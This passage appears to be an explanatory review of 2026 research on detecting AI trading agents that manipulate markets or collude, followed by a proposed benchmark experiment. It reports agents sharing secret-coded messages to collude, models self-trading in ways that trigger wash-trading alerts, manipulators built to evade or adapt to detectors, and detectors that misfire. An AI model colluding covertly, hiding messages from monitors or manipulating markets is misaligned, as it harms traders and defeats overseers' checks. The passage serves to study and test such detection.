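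*When Firms Learn to Game the Rules* (2026) simulated firms that learned from how a regulator treated them. Even with high penalties, rules that were easier to compute led more firms to operate close to the limit. Measures against gaming reduced open rule-breaking by about a third. *Co-Evolving Behavioral Agents and Detectors for Adaptive Information Operations* (2026) let both sides learn, but it studied accounts that spread propaganda. Agents and detectors adapted to each other in ten games, and the researchers then trained new detectors on the resulting agents, ordered by how often detectors had missed them. A similar experiment on trading would show whether a detector could keep up with manipulators.

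### What researchers tried in 2026

As of early December 2026, no published study appears to have tested every family of graph detectors on a single market with both known AI manipulators and honest AI traders. Several studies have tested part of this.

Nandi and colleagues also gave language-model agents lawful tasks in 1,680 simulated sessions. When Claude Sonnet 5.5 acted as a market maker without any controls, it traded with its own waiting orders in 10 of 30 sessions. Adding one sentence about proper conduct to its instructions reduced this to 2 of 30. Claude Haiku 5.5 traded with itself in 3 of 240. Nobody had told the models to inflate volume, so the self-trades look more like mistakes than manipulation, but they would still trigger a wash-trading alert. Software that checked orders in advance stopped all the self-trades, but it also blocked other orders, and Sonnet completed about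 15% less two-sided trading. Each session tested only one account, so the study couldn't evaluate searches for coordinated accounts.

*Detecting Covert Collusion between AI Agents through Partner-Outsider Positive Listening* (Denamganaï, 2026) reused the simulated auction from Agrawal and colleagues' study. In 40 of 50 markets, two sellers shared a bonus for their combined profit, and in half of those 40, one also sent the other instructions in a secret code. A language model that read all the sellers' messages flagged 35 of the 40 markets with collusion (87.5%) and 9 of the 10 without it (90%), so its flags were not evidence of collusion.

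The "honest" label was also questionable, because sellers that weren't told to collude still discussed minimum prices. In a second test, Denamganaï reworded a message and compared how the intended partner and an outsider reacted. The test detected the secret code but missed sellers that shared a bonus and sent only neutral messages.

An instruction to collude is also a poor label because an agent may refuse. Mohsin and Rahman (2026), in *What Do Collusion Probes Read?*, included agents that refused in their simulated committees. One detector that examined the models' internal activity flagged 88% of the agents that colluded and 85% of those that refused, because it had mostly learned to recognise the instruction. A simple rule based on the votes identified colluding groups almost perfectly, but it found nothing before the vote. Mohsin and Rahman recommend including refusals and other honest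 behaviour that resembles collusion, counting failed attempts, and scoring detectors before the outcome is known.

Two other simulations created manipulators but didn't test any way of detecting them. *Agentic AI in Automated Markets* (Aldridge, Belleau-Bhowmik et al., 2026) trained a manipulator by rewarding it for frequent trading, but it never interacted with the other agents. *WolfSociety* (Zhang, Lu-Liang et al., 2026) simulated groups of up to 2,000 agents and included a wash-trading scenario, but its main scenario was a pump-and-dump. In that scenario, half of the largest groups collapsed when only 2.2% of agents were harmful. Tests of detectors should therefore include markets where manipulators are rare, since they can still do serious damage.

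### The missing experiment

A decisive test would put all four kinds of coordination in one simulated market and match each with honest behaviour that looks similar.

| Case | Agents to catch | Honest agents for comparison |
|---|---|---|
| One principal, many agents | Trade with each other to inflate volume | Split one large purchase between accounts |
| Agreement by message | Agree on a price and keep to it | Receive the same proposal and refuse |
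| Coordination through prices | Learn to keep orders small and punish larger ones | Have the same information and compete |
| Shared model | None | Belong to strangers and have no contact |

Researchers would record what each agent was told separately from what it did. For learning traders, they would also need the forced-deviation test, since *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?* concludes that evidence based on outcomes is "insufficient in either direction".

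One team would build the traders, and another would choose the detectors' settings without seeing the test data. The researchers would then score circle searches, partner scores, co-trading networks and centrality on the same trades. They would report each case separately, because an average could hide the fact that a detector catches every wash trader but also flags every group of unrelated traders that use the same model. In a second round, the manipulators would learn from the flags, and the researchers would measure how quickly each detector's catch rate fell.

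The test would need many honest accounts. If manipulators make up 0.1% of a market, a detector that catches 90% of them needs a false-alarm rate below about 0.1% for half of its flags to be right. To show a rate that low with 95% confidence, it would have to clear about 3,000 independent honest accounts with no false alarms. Accounts that share a model in one simulation aren't independent, so researchers would have to repeat the simulation many times. Cost may not be a serious obstacle for small markets, since the model calls in Nandi and colleagues' 1,680 sessions cost $18.60.

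Making the simulated market realistic would be harder. Nandi and colleagues measured how strongly prices followed an imbalance between buy and sell orders in five Nasdaq stocks on one day in 2012. The estimated effect was more than 20 times as large for Microsoft as for Apple. Error rates from one simulated market might therefore not apply to another, let alone to a real one. A regulator could check by running the same detectors with the same settings on real accounts and investigating a random sample of the flags.
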